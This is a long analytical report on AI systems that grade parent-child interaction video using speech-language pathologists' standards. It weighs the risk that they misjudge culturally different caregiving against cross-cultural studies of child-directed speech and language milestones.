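# Expert Norms in AI Evaluators and Cultural Variation in How Caregivers Talk to Children

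## The argument and its terms

Speech-language pathologists assess and treat difficulties with speech, language and communication. When the client is a small child, they often watch the child with a parent, noting what each looks at, who speaks and who answers. Developers have begun to build AI systems that do some of this observation from video and grade the interaction, using pathologists' own grades as the standard. But researchers who study child-rearing around the world have described many communities where ordinary caregiving looks quite different from what pathologists tend to recommend. The worry is that such a system will identify problems in families that have none.

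Suppose a two-year-old girl kneels on the floor, watching the pieces of toy train track as she fits them together. Her father sits an arm's length away and says almost nothing. When a piece sticks, he holds the track steady while she pushes it in. A phone on the shelf films them, and an app sends the video to a model. The model cuts the video into short segments, grades how well the girl shares attention with her father in each one, and returns the grade "Poor".

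The train track scene is invented, but it resembles a real one. *Towards Aligning Multimodal LLMs with Human Experts* (Shi and Choo, 2025) describes a clip in which a child joins toy pieces together, looking down, and does not answer a parent's praise. Three speech-language pathologists all graded it Poor. The same grade might also be right for the quieter train track scene, since a child who seldom checks what a parent is attending to may have a difficulty that early help would ease. Or the parent and child may know perfectly well that they are building the track together, in a family where nobody feels a need to say so. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) reminds clinicians that cultural norms influence both eye contact and comfort with silence, the two things that count against this pair.

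### Terms

An *AI evaluator* is an AI system that grades or labels behaviour or text. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) distinguishes a language model that grades what another model wrote from one that labels material no model produced. In this report, "AI evaluator" covers both. It includes a model that scores a chatbot's advice to parents, but the more typical case is the app with the train track, which labels what people do.

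An *expert norm* is a profession's standard for what counts as good, typical or worrying. One pathologist whom Shi and Choo interviewed, for example, expects children to use gaze reliably to refer to things by the age of three. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) describes norms in general as expectations about proper conduct tied to a particular context and role. Given that description, it is natural to ask where a norm came from and how widely it applies.

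An *alignment target* is whatever developers train or test a system's outputs to match. For the app, this would probably be the labels that pathologists gave to other families' videos. Dönmez and Falenska use the phrase more narrowly, for the behaviour that people want from the system. They call the values, morals or norms that make the behaviour desirable a "normative concept", and complain that researchers often treat the two as the same. The distinction matters for the app because a model could reproduce the pathologists' labels perfectly even if the norm behind them does not suit the family being filmed.

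There is still a reasonable case for choosing expert labels. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of the idea that AI systems should simply satisfy their users' preferences, recommends instead aligning a system with the criteria for its task and role, partly because what an individual prefers may be unacceptable. The paper is not about parenting, but its point easily carries over. An app tuned to what parents like to hear would praise everybody. If the app's role is to do part of a pathologist's job, it seems natural to copy the pathologist's criteria.

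*Joint attention* is two people attending to the same thing, each aware that the other is too. A parent and child watching the same beetle are in joint attention only if each knows the other is watching it. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives much the same definition and calls joint attention necessary for a child's first words, so whether a child has it may matter a good deal. The definition doesn't mention eye contact or talk. But an observer can't see awareness on video and has to infer it from signs such as a glance, a gesture or a word, and people in different places may not use the same signs. The father who steadies the track at the right moment is giving some evidence of joint attention, and a grader who looks mainly for eye contact will miss it.

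*Child-directed speech* is speech addressed to a child. In many languages it is slower and higher-pitched than talk between adults. A father who tells his daughter, "Look, the train's going under the bridge!" is using child-directed speech. If he tells her grandmother about the train while the girl listens, the girl is hearing *overheard speech*.

To *pathologize* is to treat a healthy practice or trait as a disorder or deficiency. The app pathologizes if it labels the family's quiet "limited interaction" when the girl is learning to communicate well. *Legitimate variation* is a difference in practice that does not cause the harm the expert norm is meant to detect. If pathologists look for frequent child-directed speech because they fear language delay, but children in some community hear little of it and still learn to talk on time, then the sparse talk is legitimate variation with respect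 to language delay, though it could still matter for something else. The term always refers to a particular harm, and leaving out which harm is meant causes much confusion.

### The argument

The worry about the app can now be set out in steps.

1. The professional standards that AI evaluators learn favour particular practices, such as talking to a child about the toy in the child's hands.
2. In many communities, ordinary caregiving departs from those practices.
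3. Some of these departures do children no harm of the kind that the standard exists to detect.
4. An evaluator that has learned the standard applies it wherever people use the evaluator.

It follows that the evaluator will report faults where there are none, provided that somebody uses it in a community where the harmless departures occur and that the departures are large enough to change a grade. Both conditions seem modest, but the second could fail in practice, for instance if an evaluator gave low grades only to children who ignored every approach a parent made. The argument also doesn't establish how often false reports would occur, since it would hold whether they affected a few families in a thousand or half of them.

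Professionals often state their standards in general terms, so the claim that these standards favour particular practices is less obvious than it sounds. For example, "Share attention with the child" does not specify how to do so. Whether a standard favours one way over another depends on which signs experts accept as evidence when grading, and on the examples the evaluator learns from.

Most of the dispute is likely to be about the claim of harmlessness. Fieldworkers can establish by observation that caregivers in a community rarely talk to infants, but showing that this does the infants no harm requires evidence about how the children turn out. A practice can be old, widespread and valued by the people who follow it and still do harm. In *Cultural Responsiveness*, a page of guidance for clinicians, ASHA asks professionals to determine whether a practice is truly a cultural variation or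 is harmful to the individual. The argument requires only that some departures from expert norms be harmless, but an evaluator's maker would need to know which ones, which is much harder to establish.

The last premise describes a default that engineers can change. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) calls this default the "portability trap", in which designers build a tool for one social setting and then reuse it in another, where it may mislead or do harm. The paper traces the habit to a culture in computer science that prizes reusable code, and warns that even two court systems may differ enough that a tool made for one does not suit the other. Two clinics could differ in the same way. If a developer restricts an evaluator to families like those in its training data, or finds a way to adjust it for others, the premise is false for that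 evaluator and the conclusion no longer follows.

Hardly anyone has tested all the steps of the argument together. People who build AI evaluators and people who study caregiving across cultures have mostly worked separately, so the conclusion combines findings from two bodies of research that were not designed to be used together.

### If the experts differ

Pathologists do not always agree on a single standard, although the argument so far has referred to "the standard". This raises a second question about which standard the system should learn. Suppose one pathologist wants to see the girl look from the track to her father and back, while another is content that she responds to his help. The first would call the scene Poor, but the second might not. A developer who trains on the majority label, on one trusted clinician, or on some blend of the two has taken a side in a professional disagreement,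 perhaps without noticing. The advice to align a system with the criteria of its role does not help much when experts disagree about what those criteria are.

Whether experts agree with each other is a separate question from whether their standard suits a family's culture. A panel of pathologists who all trained in the same tradition might agree on every clip and still be wrong about the girl and her father, while a panel that disagrees on every clip might include someone who is right about them. The level of agreement among experts is therefore only weak evidence of whether their standard fits a given family.

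*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that social norms shift with culture, institutions and material conditions, and that AI systems may themselves cause some of this change, an effect it calls "performative target shift". A parenting app could have this effect. Parents who keep getting low grades for quiet play may start to narrate it. If enough of them do, the app's standard will describe the community better than it used to, and a later study may find that the evaluator fits rather well. That finding would not be evidence that the quiet play had ever done any harm.

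### Why it matters that a machine does the grading

Human clinicians can also misjudge unfamiliar families, and did so before AI evaluators existed, so it is fair to ask what the software adds to the problem.

The most obvious difference is that a model can assess far more families than a clinician can. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for testing AI models on videos of young children with their caregivers, describes coding such video by hand as slow, expensive and a common bottleneck. It says automation would lower the cost of video-based programmes and let people use them in more settings. That is a benefit, but it also means applying the standard to families whom no pathologist would otherwise have judged. Automation also makes the mistakes uniform. A family that doubts one clinician can go to another, who may have worked with families like theirs, but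 a second app that runs on the same model will tend to repeat the first one's error. A developer can correct a fault everywhere at once, which nobody can do with several thousand clinicians, but only after someone has found it.

A clinician can also ask how the girl behaves with her grandmother, whether anyone in the family chats during play, and whether she has changed since the spring. The app has only a few minutes of video. *More Than 1v1* (Shi and Choo, 2026), a later paper on the same line of work, reports that pathologists recognised a model's structured observations as much like their own notes, but pointed out that the model could not compare them with a child's case history or course of development. This limit comes from how developers have built such systems so far, and they could presumably supply some of the missing history. Without it, an evaluator lacks the information that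 a careful clinician would use to tell a quiet family from a struggling child.

A tidy timeline with a grade for every few seconds looks like a professional assessment, and Shi and Choo warn in the 2026 paper of "the appearance of expertise without accountability". They expect that parents may trust structured feedback too much, even when the app presents it as a suggestion, and may take a low grade as a verdict on their competence as parents. They also think such tools are unlikely to stay in small clinics and could spread to telehealth platforms, parenting apps, insurance schemes and schools.

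A serious counterargument is that many families, especially in rural and underserved areas, have little access to a speech-language pathologist, and a fallible evaluator might serve them better than nothing. Whether it would depends on whether it tends to miss difficulties or raise false alarms. A missed difficulty leaves a family roughly where it was, unless the good grade leads them not to seek help. A false alarm causes worry, and perhaps a long wait for an appointment they did not need. It is also quite possible that the families with the least access to a clinic are the least like the families on whom the standard was based, in which case the same people would receive both the benefits and the errors.

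### Three ways to get the grade wrong

The argument doesn't cover grades that are wrong because the model misperceived what happened. Suppose the girl did look up at her father for half a second, but the model recorded her gaze as fixed on the track. Anyone who replays the video can catch this error, and a better model would make it less often.

Or suppose a human clinician sees everything correctly but notes a suspected disorder without asking how people in the girl's community usually play with children. This clinician has *misapplied* the profession's standard. Under ASHA's guidance, a case history should compare a person's communication with that of others from the same community, and a test score is invalid for someone whom the test's reference group does not reflect. Training and supervision are the usual remedies. An evaluator can learn the same error from the labels of clinicians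 who made it.

The argument concerns an evaluator that applies a standard that does not fit the family in the clip. The model accurately identifies what happens and grades it as competent pathologists would, but the grade is still wrong because lowered eyes and silence do not mean in this family what they mean under the standard. Improving the model's perception or matching the experts more closely will not fix this. Somebody has to change the criteria or stop using the evaluator on such families.

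The line between misapplying a standard and applying one that does not fit is not always clear. The profession tells clinicians to consider culture, so a grade that ignores culture arguably breaks the profession's rules and does not show a fault in the standard. But the profession's guidance includes both criteria for a good interaction and an instruction to hold those criteria back when they may not apply, and a set of graded clips mostly records the criteria. A clinician who skips the instruction breaks a rule that an evaluator trained only on the grades was never taught, so the evaluator will go on grading where a conscientious clinician would have stopped to ask.

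The usual test of an evaluator compares its grades with those of experts on clips it has not seen. This will expose many misperceptions and show where the evaluator departs from what the experts do. It cannot show that the experts' standard does not fit, because the test labels reflect the same standard as the training labels. To find out whether "Poor" was the wrong grade for the girl with the train track, someone would have to follow children like her and see how well they learn to communicate.

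## How professional standards enter an AI evaluator

Anyone who builds an evaluator for family video has to choose videos, find people to grade them, decide what the grades will be and instruct a model. A professional standard can enter through any of these choices, often without anyone writing it down. Shi and Choo's study of joint attention is the fullest example to check this against, because they publish their prompts (the written instructions to the model), list their videos and report how the experts graded.

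Shi and Choo asked three speech-language pathologists to mark where the child's joint attention was strong or poor in 25 YouTube videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts video, then described each five-second segment, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded the descriptions. Both models date from 2025, and much stronger ones now exist. They call the work exploratory and claim no clinical use for it.

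### Choosing the videos

Shi and Choo searched for phrases such as "floor time with child" and "talk to your baby", which are themselves parenting advice. They wanted continuous footage of one parent with one child, so a video of a toddler playing among cousins would not have qualified. Many of the videos they found were demonstrations that clinicians and trainers had filmed for parents. Sixteen of the 25 titles mention Parent–Child Interaction Therapy, a programme in which therapists coach parents while they play with a child. Five of those videos each model one of the programme's PRIDE skills (praise, reflection, imitation, description and enjoyment). Three more model the questions, commands and negative talk that parents are taught to avoid.

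This is a definite view of good parenting, but Shi and Choo had the experts grade only the child's joint attention, not the parents, so no label ranks praising a child above asking a question. The parenting standard enters only through the clips themselves, which mostly show adults demonstrating a technique. Even the clips of what to avoid come from the same programme. A father who plays well and says almost nothing is probably rare in this material. The evaluator might not give his daughter a lower grade, but it would have few similar examples to base the grade on.

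### Choosing the experts and the grades

All three pathologists hold certificates in *It Takes Two to Talk* and *More Than Words*, two Hanen Centre programmes that teach parents to encourage a child's communication. They also trained in DIR Floortime, which stresses emotional connection and following the child's lead. Shi and Choo count the pathologists' work in several countries as a source of cultural understanding, and it may well be one. The pathologists often disagreed about particular segments, but because they share so much training, they seem unlikely to question whether parents should be working on a child's communication during play.

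The three experts told Shi and Choo that joint attention comes and goes during play, and one thought that a child who stared at a parent throughout would seem unusual. None of them believed that every five seconds should contain joint attention, although grading it at that interval suggests that it should. Two of them said that the overall balance is what matters. Separate grades for 638 segments don't show that balance unless someone combines them, perhaps in the colour bar for the whole video that one expert suggested.

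The experts marked only the passages they thought Strong or Poor, and Shi and Choo labelled everything else Moderate. The Moderate label therefore covers play that an expert judged middling, moments when there was little to share, and passages that an expert did not stop to judge. Each expert had about 80 minutes to get through some 53 minutes of video, and the scale had no "can't tell" option.

Each segment's final label was the one that at least two of the three experts had given it. Because unmarked segments counted as Moderate by default, a segment that one expert marked Poor and the other two left unmarked became Moderate. The experts gave 113 Poor labels in total, but only 10 segments ended up Poor. Those 10 segments can account for at most 30 of the labels, so the procedure overrode or discarded at least 83. It also dropped 23 segments on which the three experts gave three different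 grades. That left 615 segments, of which 136 were Strong, 469 Moderate and 10 Poor.

The resulting labels are lenient, since the experts jointly found fault with only 1.6% of the segments. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about wrongly finding fault. But ten examples are hardly enough for a model to learn what Poor means, and one expert pointed out that poor joint attention is often more important to detect.

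### A segment that all three experts called Poor

Video 9 opens with the clip mentioned earlier, in which a child looks down while joining toy pieces and doesn't answer a parent's praise. According to its title, the video shows a parent modeling praise. The parent sits on the floor facing the child, looks towards the child and the toys, and says, "Ooh, I like the way you're connecting those guys." Shi and Choo attribute the grade to a lack of reciprocity or shared focus.

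In a segment of Video 2, a parent picks up some Lego and says "Tower", while a child lying on the floor handles the blocks and starts to guess what they could be. Neither looks at the other. All three experts rated this segment Moderate. The clearest difference between the two children is that the second one talked.

The experts' judgement of this clip fairly directly supports the premise that the professional standard favours particular practices. They saw no sign that the child was aware of the parent; a glance or a reply would presumably have been enough. Five seconds of video is too short to show whether they were right about the child, but the parent was demonstrating a recommended skill. In Shi and Choo's follow-up study with families, the pathologists wanted to keep labels like "Poor" away from parents.

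### Turning the video into words

Shi and Choo noticed that all three experts relied on gaze, action and vocalisation, so they had Gemini describe each for the parent and the child in short factual sentences. Two members of the research team checked every description. Averaged over the videos, Gemini was right about action 88% of the time, vocalisation 87% and gaze 86%. It got all three right in 81% of segments. Some errors bear directly on joint attention. In one video, Gemini repeatedly reported that a child looking at a toy aeroplane was looking at the parent.

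The choice of cues seems less slanted than it might have been, since the description includes actions, such as a father steadying a piece of track for his daughter. But if the two are silent and both look at the track, the description will show no vocalisation and no eye contact, so the case for joint attention will depend on what their hands do. Emotional expression has no category of its own, though one of the experts noted that younger children often rely on it.

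The definition in the prompt matters at least as much. *Towards Multimodal Large-Language Models for Parent-Child Interaction* (Shi, Le and Choo, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, defined joint attention for its models as the child "making eye contact and being fully engaged with the parent". That wording came from interviews with two pathologists. The later prompt describes sharing attention by coordinating actions, vocalisations or gaze, and it counts looking at a shared object as gaze. A girl who never looks up from her train track can therefore show joint attention under the later definition, but not under the earlier one. The group changed the standard by rewriting a sentence, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct a standard, but also shows how easily one can enter an evaluator unnoticed.

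Before the grading stage, the team corrected Gemini's mistakes by hand. Fewer than 15% of the entries needed correction. GPT-4.1 therefore worked from more accurate descriptions than an automatic system would have had, and Shi and Choo say its results are probably an upper bound.

### Turning the words into a grade

GPT-4.1 graded each video with two different prompts. The first assigned it the role of a speech-language pathologist, defined joint attention and called for a grade for every segment. The second added the experts' labels for segments from the other 24 videos. The table compares both with a program that always answers "Moderate". Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

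| | GPT-4.1 without examples | GPT-4.1 with examples | Always "Moderate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Kappa | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Poor segments found, out of 10 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Share of "Poor" grades that matched the experts | 0.04 | 0.04 | none given |
| Segments graded "Poor" (calculated) | about 155–200 | about 45–57 | 0 |

Always answering "Moderate" gives higher accuracy because that grade is so common. The rise in kappa shows that GPT-4.1 learned something about the experts' grading from the examples, but not much.

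The last row is calculated from the two above it. Without examples, GPT-4.1 identified 7 of the 10 segments that the experts rated Poor (a recall of 0.70), but the experts agreed with only about 4% of its Poor ratings (a precision of 0.04). It therefore rated about 175 segments Poor (7 divided by 0.04), or roughly 155 to 200 allowing for rounding. That is between a quarter and a third of the footage, most of which shows children whom Shi and Choo describe as likely neurotypical.

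Most of these false alarms can't have come from the three experts' labels, because GPT-4.1 was given none of them. It had a definition, the word "Poor" and whatever it had learned about children in training. If that training included a lot of clinical and parenting advice, then professional standards were already part of the evaluator before any expert graded a clip. This is plausible, but the study doesn't trace the source of the harshness. It also doesn't report what the wrongly flagged children were doing, so we can't tell whether they were the quiet ones.

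With examples, GPT-4.1 gave far fewer Poor grades but found only two of the ten segments the experts had graded Poor. It seems to have learned how rarely the experts give that grade, but not why they give it. The recall estimate is very rough because each of the ten segments accounts for ten percentage points.

The format of the examples may be part of the problem, because they contain only the descriptions and the label, without the short reason the experts wrote for each grade. In one example labeled Poor, a parent asks, "Are you getting the trains ready?" The child pushes pieces of wooden track together, says "Train" and looks down at them. In another, labeled Strong, a child silently moves a piece across a game board while looking down at the board. From the descriptions alone, these grades look reversed. The experts presumably saw something in the videos that the descriptions leave out,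 but a model working from the text has to infer what that was and could easily conclude that playing with a train track is a bad sign.

The prompt, as published, doesn't mention the child's age either. The children ranged from infants to early school age, and all three experts said they expect different signs at different ages. An evaluator that omits an adjustment every expert makes is unlikely to include one for culture, which nobody asked the experts to spell out. The study supports, to this extent, the premise that an evaluator applies its standard wherever people use it. But the study compared no cultures and involved only three experts, so it can't show what happens when such an evaluator grades a family unlike those in the videos.

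### False alarms in newer models

Newer models still raise false alarms when asked directly for a verdict. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 43 clips of preschool children that caregivers had filmed at home. Twelve of the clips showed autistic children and 31 showed typically developing ones. In each of three runs, the model flagged the same nine typically developing children as autistic, along with a few others who varied between runs.

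Li and colleagues then redesigned the system so that Gemini no longer gives the verdict. Gemini lists what happens and when, a second model that never sees the video adjusts the list for the child's age, and a fixed formula adds up the evidence. A failure to respond counts only if an adult has just made a bid for the child's attention, for instance by calling the child's name, pointing or holding out a toy. Gemini also has to record ordinary sociable behaviour as counter-evidence. The share of typical children whom the system correctly cleared rose from 62% to 95%, and it no longer flagged any typical child in all three runs. Most of the improvement came from separating observation from judgement, and the rules about bids and counter-evidence added a few points. However, the share of autistic children it detected fell from 86% to 64%. They also chose the formula's cut-offs using the same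 small group of children.

Under the rule about bids, the child's silence in Video 9 might not have counted against them, because praise does not obviously call for a reply. Nobody has tried the rule on Shi and Choo's clips, but it shows that a standard can require checking whether a child had any occasion to respond before treating silence as a fault.

Some false alarms have little to do with the standard. Prescott, Kommineni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models*, tested whether several open models could follow a clinical scoring guide that breaks each score into yes-or-no questions. One question asks whether a child uses some unusual kind of speech other than repetition. Trained coders had answered no for 28 segments, and the best model, Gemma 4 12B, answered yes for 21 of them. It treated ordinary talk about the task as a sign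 of atypical language. In another case, the transcription software turned "A cookie!" into "I'm cookie", which the model treated as an odd way of referring to oneself. Neither error came from the scoring guide. Counting false alarms in an unfamiliar community won't separate errors like these from any caused by a standard that doesn't fit that community.

Models can also err on the lenient side. Honarmand, Azizian and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning a multimodal large language model for clinician-grade autism behavioral scoring*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro at first missed 33 of 49 autistic children and wrongly flagged 6 of 50 neurotypical ones. After they trained it further on 400 videos that clinicians had scored for 30 behaviours, it missed 18 and wrongly flagged 10. Its average kappa with the clinicians rose from 0.40 to 0.56, with one of the largest gains on joint attention. Honarmand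 and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model moving towards "the clinician's scoring conventions" and away from its general assumptions about typical children. A few hundred labelled videos can therefore teach a model a profession's standard quite effectively, which makes it more important that the standard suits the families. The scoring sheet also let clinicians record that they couldn't observe a behaviour, and the model largely learned when to do the same.

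Models are also still weak at perception. When *Before Words, Beyond Speech* asked them about shared attention in short clips, the best general-purpose model tested was right 62% of the time, compared with 93% for people. The paper favors specific questions like these to overall ratings of engagement, partly because experts disagree about what such ratings mean.

### Evaluators in use

Researchers already use language models to rate how parents and children talk. In *The Promise of LLMs for Measuring Parent–Child Interaction*, Kalil, Lu and Sarrazin (2026) describe using them this way for Chat2Learn, a programme they developed to encourage parents and children to talk. Their system rates the child's creativity and measures how closely each turn relates to the previous one, how much the talk goes beyond the here and now, and how often questions occur. They report that language models are better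 at measuring surface features, such as types of question, than warmth or the support a parent gives.

One of Shi and Choo's videos teaches parents to avoid questions. The two programmes may differ for good reason, since one is meant to encourage conversation and the other to stop the parent from directing the play. But if a developer turned both into scores, a parent who asked a lot of questions could do well on one and badly on the other.

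Other projects build in a preference for more talk. *PACEE* (2025), a prototype that helps parents discuss emotions with young children, counts minutes, turns and words, and treats longer sessions as a sign of greater engagement. *Beyond Length* (2026) uses language models to score children's replies for independence and for how far they expand on what came before. *AI could power insights into childhood language development* (Beketova, 2026) reports that University of Chicago researchers use machine learning to analyse the pitch and clarity of parents' voices. It also describes a promising programme that teaches parents to tune in, talk more and take turns. "Talk more" is an explicit preference for a particular practice. One of the Chicago researchers also cautioned that voice analysis misses eye contact and touch.

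Autism screening is closer to routine use than Shi and Choo's grader. In 2024, *Can Generic LLMs Help Analyze Child-Adult Interactions Involving Children with Autism*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues, compared small models with untrained people, and the models were better at judging children's language level from ten transcripts. By September 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had built a model for screening that takes in video, audio and dialogue, described in *A multimodal large language model for evidence-based autism spectrum disorder screening*. Honarmand and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised a device based on machine learning from home videos, and that the device has reached clinical practice. Shi and Choo's grader is still a research prototype, and Asia Research News' *AI can observe child behaviour* reports that the team thinks any version for parents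 would need far more testing.

Testing across communities has barely begun. Li and colleagues studied children in one country and say that fairness across cultures is untested. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* includes clips from ten countries and finds only modest differences in accuracy between continents, which suggests that models can describe unfamiliar families about as well as familiar ones. But it doesn't test how models grade people. About 80% of its clips were also chosen because the people in them looked at each other or at the same object. If families somewhere share attention mainly through touch or posture, the benchmark would mostly contain the moments when they shared it by looking.

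The study by Honarmand and colleagues comes closest to testing judgement across communities. It used videos from the United States, YouTube and two hospitals in Bangladesh, and 12 of the 50 neurotypical children in the final test were Bangladeshi. The results combine all three sources, so they do not show whether the ten children the model wrongly flagged came evenly from each source or mostly from Bangladesh.

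## How much children are spoken to across communities

Some of the systems described above count how much parents and children say, and the Chicago programme advises parents to talk more. If "talk more" is the standard, the argument holds only if caregivers in some communities direct much less speech to small children than the standard recommends, and those children still avoid the harm it is meant to prevent, presumably slow language development. Researchers have studied both questions, but they have measured the amount of talk much more thoroughly than its effects.

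### The low estimates

The Tsimane farm, fish and hunt in the Bolivian lowlands. Between 2002 and 2005, anthropologists visited households in six of their villages for two or three hours at a time, and every half hour noted what each person was doing and with whom. Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues (2019), in *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population*, searched the 43,903 direct observations for talk. Somebody was talking to the infant in only 18 of the 1,546 observations of infants under a year old, or about 0.7 minutes per hour of daylight. The estimate stayed below one minute per hour until age four.

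At the same times and places, the Tsimane spent about four minutes an hour talking one-on-one to somebody else, so they are not simply quiet people. Children aged eight to eleven were spoken to one-on-one for about as long. The observers were recording all sorts of activity, so neither they nor the families had much reason to exaggerate or understate how much people talked.

Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow (2012), in *Language input and acquisition in a Mayan village*, filmed children at home in a Yucatec Mayan village in Mexico and in large families in Chicago. At 13 months, the Mayan children heard 55 utterances an hour addressed to them, while American children of about the same age heard 605. The gap was roughly threefold at age two and almost fivefold by about two and a half. These figures come from six to nine Mayan children and nine American ones, so one or two unusually talkative families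 could shift them substantially. In the oldest group, about 60% of the speech around the children was addressed to them in both places, so the Mayan children of that age heard less directed speech because they heard less speech altogether.

Differences within a country can be large too. Cristia and colleagues cite a study in which Dutch 13-month-olds heard 436 directed utterances an hour, urban Mozambican children 207 and rural Mozambican children 43.

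Tseltal Mayan mothers in the highlands of Chiapas, Mexico, carry their infants on their backs for most of the day, and anthropologists had reported that the mothers rarely talk to them. Casillas, Brown and Levinson checked this in *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, using day-long audio recordings of ten children under three. A native speaker who knew all the families helped identify who was talking to whom. In randomly chosen clips, the children heard an average of 3.63 minutes per hour of speech addressed to them and 21.05 minutes per hour addressed to other people.

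In *Early language experience in a Papuan community*, Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020) recorded ten children on Rossel Island, Papua New Guinea. The children heard 3.13 minutes of directed speech an hour, slightly less than the Tseltal children, and 35.90 minutes of speech addressed to others. Casillas and colleagues had expected plenty of directed speech because people on Rossel Island pass babies from one caregiver to another and talk to them face to face, treating them as partners in conversation much as middle-class North Americans do. They conclude that the amount of directed speech depends more on how people live, in large farming households with a lot of work to do, than on what they believe about talking to babies. If so, a low count is poor evidence that a caregiver is uninterested in conversation with the child.

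### A comparison with the same method everywhere

Casillas and colleagues put the Tseltal figure at about a third of the North American estimate then available. But *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* (Bunce, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2024) compared five groups using nearly identical sampling and labelling, and the gap mostly disappeared. The table gives average minutes of speech per hour, excluding pauses. It includes the same Tseltal and Rossel children, whose figures differ slightly in places because of small differences in the analysis.

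| Group | Children | Addressed to the child | Addressed to adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American English | 29 | 3.49 | 8.06 |
| UK English | 10 | 3.69 | 4.38 |
| Argentinian Spanish | 10 | 4.77 | 10.83 |
| Tseltal | 10 | 3.54 | 11.08 |
| Yélî Dnye (Rossel Island) | 10 | 3.13 | 19.87 |

North American, Argentinian, Tseltal and Rossel children hear similar amounts of directed speech on average, although Bunce and colleagues had predicted that the North American children would hear more. Individual North American children range from none to about ten minutes an hour. The groups differ much more in how many people are around. A Rossel child had about six other people talking nearby in a typical clip, and a North American child about two. After adjusting for the number and type of talkers, Bunce and colleagues found a lower rate of directed speech on Rossel Island, but the extra talkers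 made up for the difference.

This weakens the second premise as it concerns the total amount of talk. If ordinary North American families also speak to a small child for only three or four minutes an hour, then the advice to talk more does not describe what they already do. Many families in all five groups would have to talk more to follow it.

However, the comparison could easily have missed real differences, because four of the five groups contain only ten children. Agreement between annotators about who was being addressed ranged from fairly poor to good (kappa of 0.32 to 0.64), although most disagreements were about whether a given person was talking. The five groups also don't include the Tsimane or the Yucatec Maya, which have some of the lowest estimates.

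### Why the estimates differ so much

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what researchers counted. The Tsimane observers noted what people were doing at a single moment, listed at most two activities per person, and recorded a partner only when the talk was with one individual, so a remark to a group of children would not have counted as directed to any of them. Observers in several studies from the 1970s instead marked every five-second interval in which a caretaker vocalised to an infant, which picks up more talk. Cristia and colleagues report that, by this method, infants in a !Kung hunter-gatherer camp in southern Africa heard talk in 10% of intervals, more than working-class infants in Boston (7%) but less than middle-class ones (15%).

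Published estimates of how much children are spoken to vary more than tenfold for the Tsimane alone. Bunce and colleagues cite recent estimates as low as half a minute per hour. In their Rossel Island study, Casillas and colleagues cite a range of 3.1 to 7.8 minutes per hour from daylong recordings, depending on what speech is included.

People who film at home for an hour also usually choose a time when the child is awake and has company, whereas random clips from daylong audio include naps and long quiet stretches. Parents may also talk more when they can see a camera. Utterances in the Tseltal recordings lasted about a second. If those in Chicago were the same length, 605 utterances an hour would come to roughly ten minutes of speech, three times the North American average in the table.

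The earlier North American estimate also came from daylong audio, so filming cannot explain the whole difference. Annotators in that study classified utterances by whether they sounded like typical speech to children. Bunce and colleagues counted only utterances addressed to the recorded child alone. A sing-song remark to the recorded child's older brother could count under the first definition but not the second.

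A far larger sample would reduce the role of chance but would not necessarily solve this problem. Bergelson and colleagues (2023) analysed recordings of 1,001 children using LENA, a wearable recorder whose software estimates how much adults talk near a child. Bunce and colleagues point out that automatic systems cannot yet reliably distinguish speech to children from speech to adults across different settings. A study like this can therefore show how much adult talk surrounds children, but not how much of it was addressed to them.

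The rates can also change within a few years. *Changing language input following market integration in a Yucatec Mayan community* compares 29 infants in two groups recorded six years apart and finds that speech addressed to infants fell as the community became more involved in the market economy. The decline may be surprising, since urban families generally talk to infants more than rural ones do. An evaluator adjusted to the older Yucatec figures would have been out of date by the second set of recordings.

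All this makes it risky to compare figures from different studies, and it is unclear which of them, if any, would predict what a parenting app records. A few minutes of planned play is more like the busiest moments of the day, which Casillas and colleagues sampled separately. In those clips, Tseltal children heard 13.28 minutes of directed speech an hour, nearly four times their usual rate, and Rossel children heard 14.45. A family with a low daily total could therefore seem talkative on video, but it could also seem unusually quiet if adults there don't normally sit down to play with toddlers.

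### When the children start to talk

Casillas and colleagues sorted the sounds children made in the Tseltal village and on Rossel Island, more than 4,000 from each, into early babble, speech-like babble, single words and word combinations. Western children typically produce speech-like babble at around seven months, first words at around a year and first combinations just after 18 months. The children in both communities followed much the same timetable, and all five Tseltal children aged 14 months or older produced some combinations. Casillas and colleagues add that most Tseltal children are competent speakers by age five, when they also do chores and help look after younger siblings.

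These results are hard to reconcile with the view that children need a great deal of directed speech before they can begin to talk. They are weaker evidence that hearing little of it does no harm. Each study covers ten children of different ages on a single day, so the evidence for each stage of development comes from one or two children, and a delay of a few months could go unnoticed. Casillas and colleagues also excluded two of the 57 Rossel children they had recorded because of developmental delays. This is sensible when describing typical development, but it means the study can't show whether delays are more or less common on Rossel than elsewhere.

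The milestones also don't measure how many words a child knows. In the Rossel Island paper, Casillas and colleagues accept that directed speech may well affect vocabulary there as it does elsewhere. Their impression is that the resulting differences in vocabulary matter little to whether a child becomes a full member of the community, but they did not measure this.

Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, tested comprehension in 21 Tseltal infants aged 5 to 15 months, none of whom could walk yet. Each infant sat on the mother's lap in a small felt tent, facing two screens, one showing, for instance, a baby and the other some corn. The mother kept her eyes closed so she could not give the answer away, and repeated a sentence she heard over headphones. The researchers then measured how long the infant looked at each screen.

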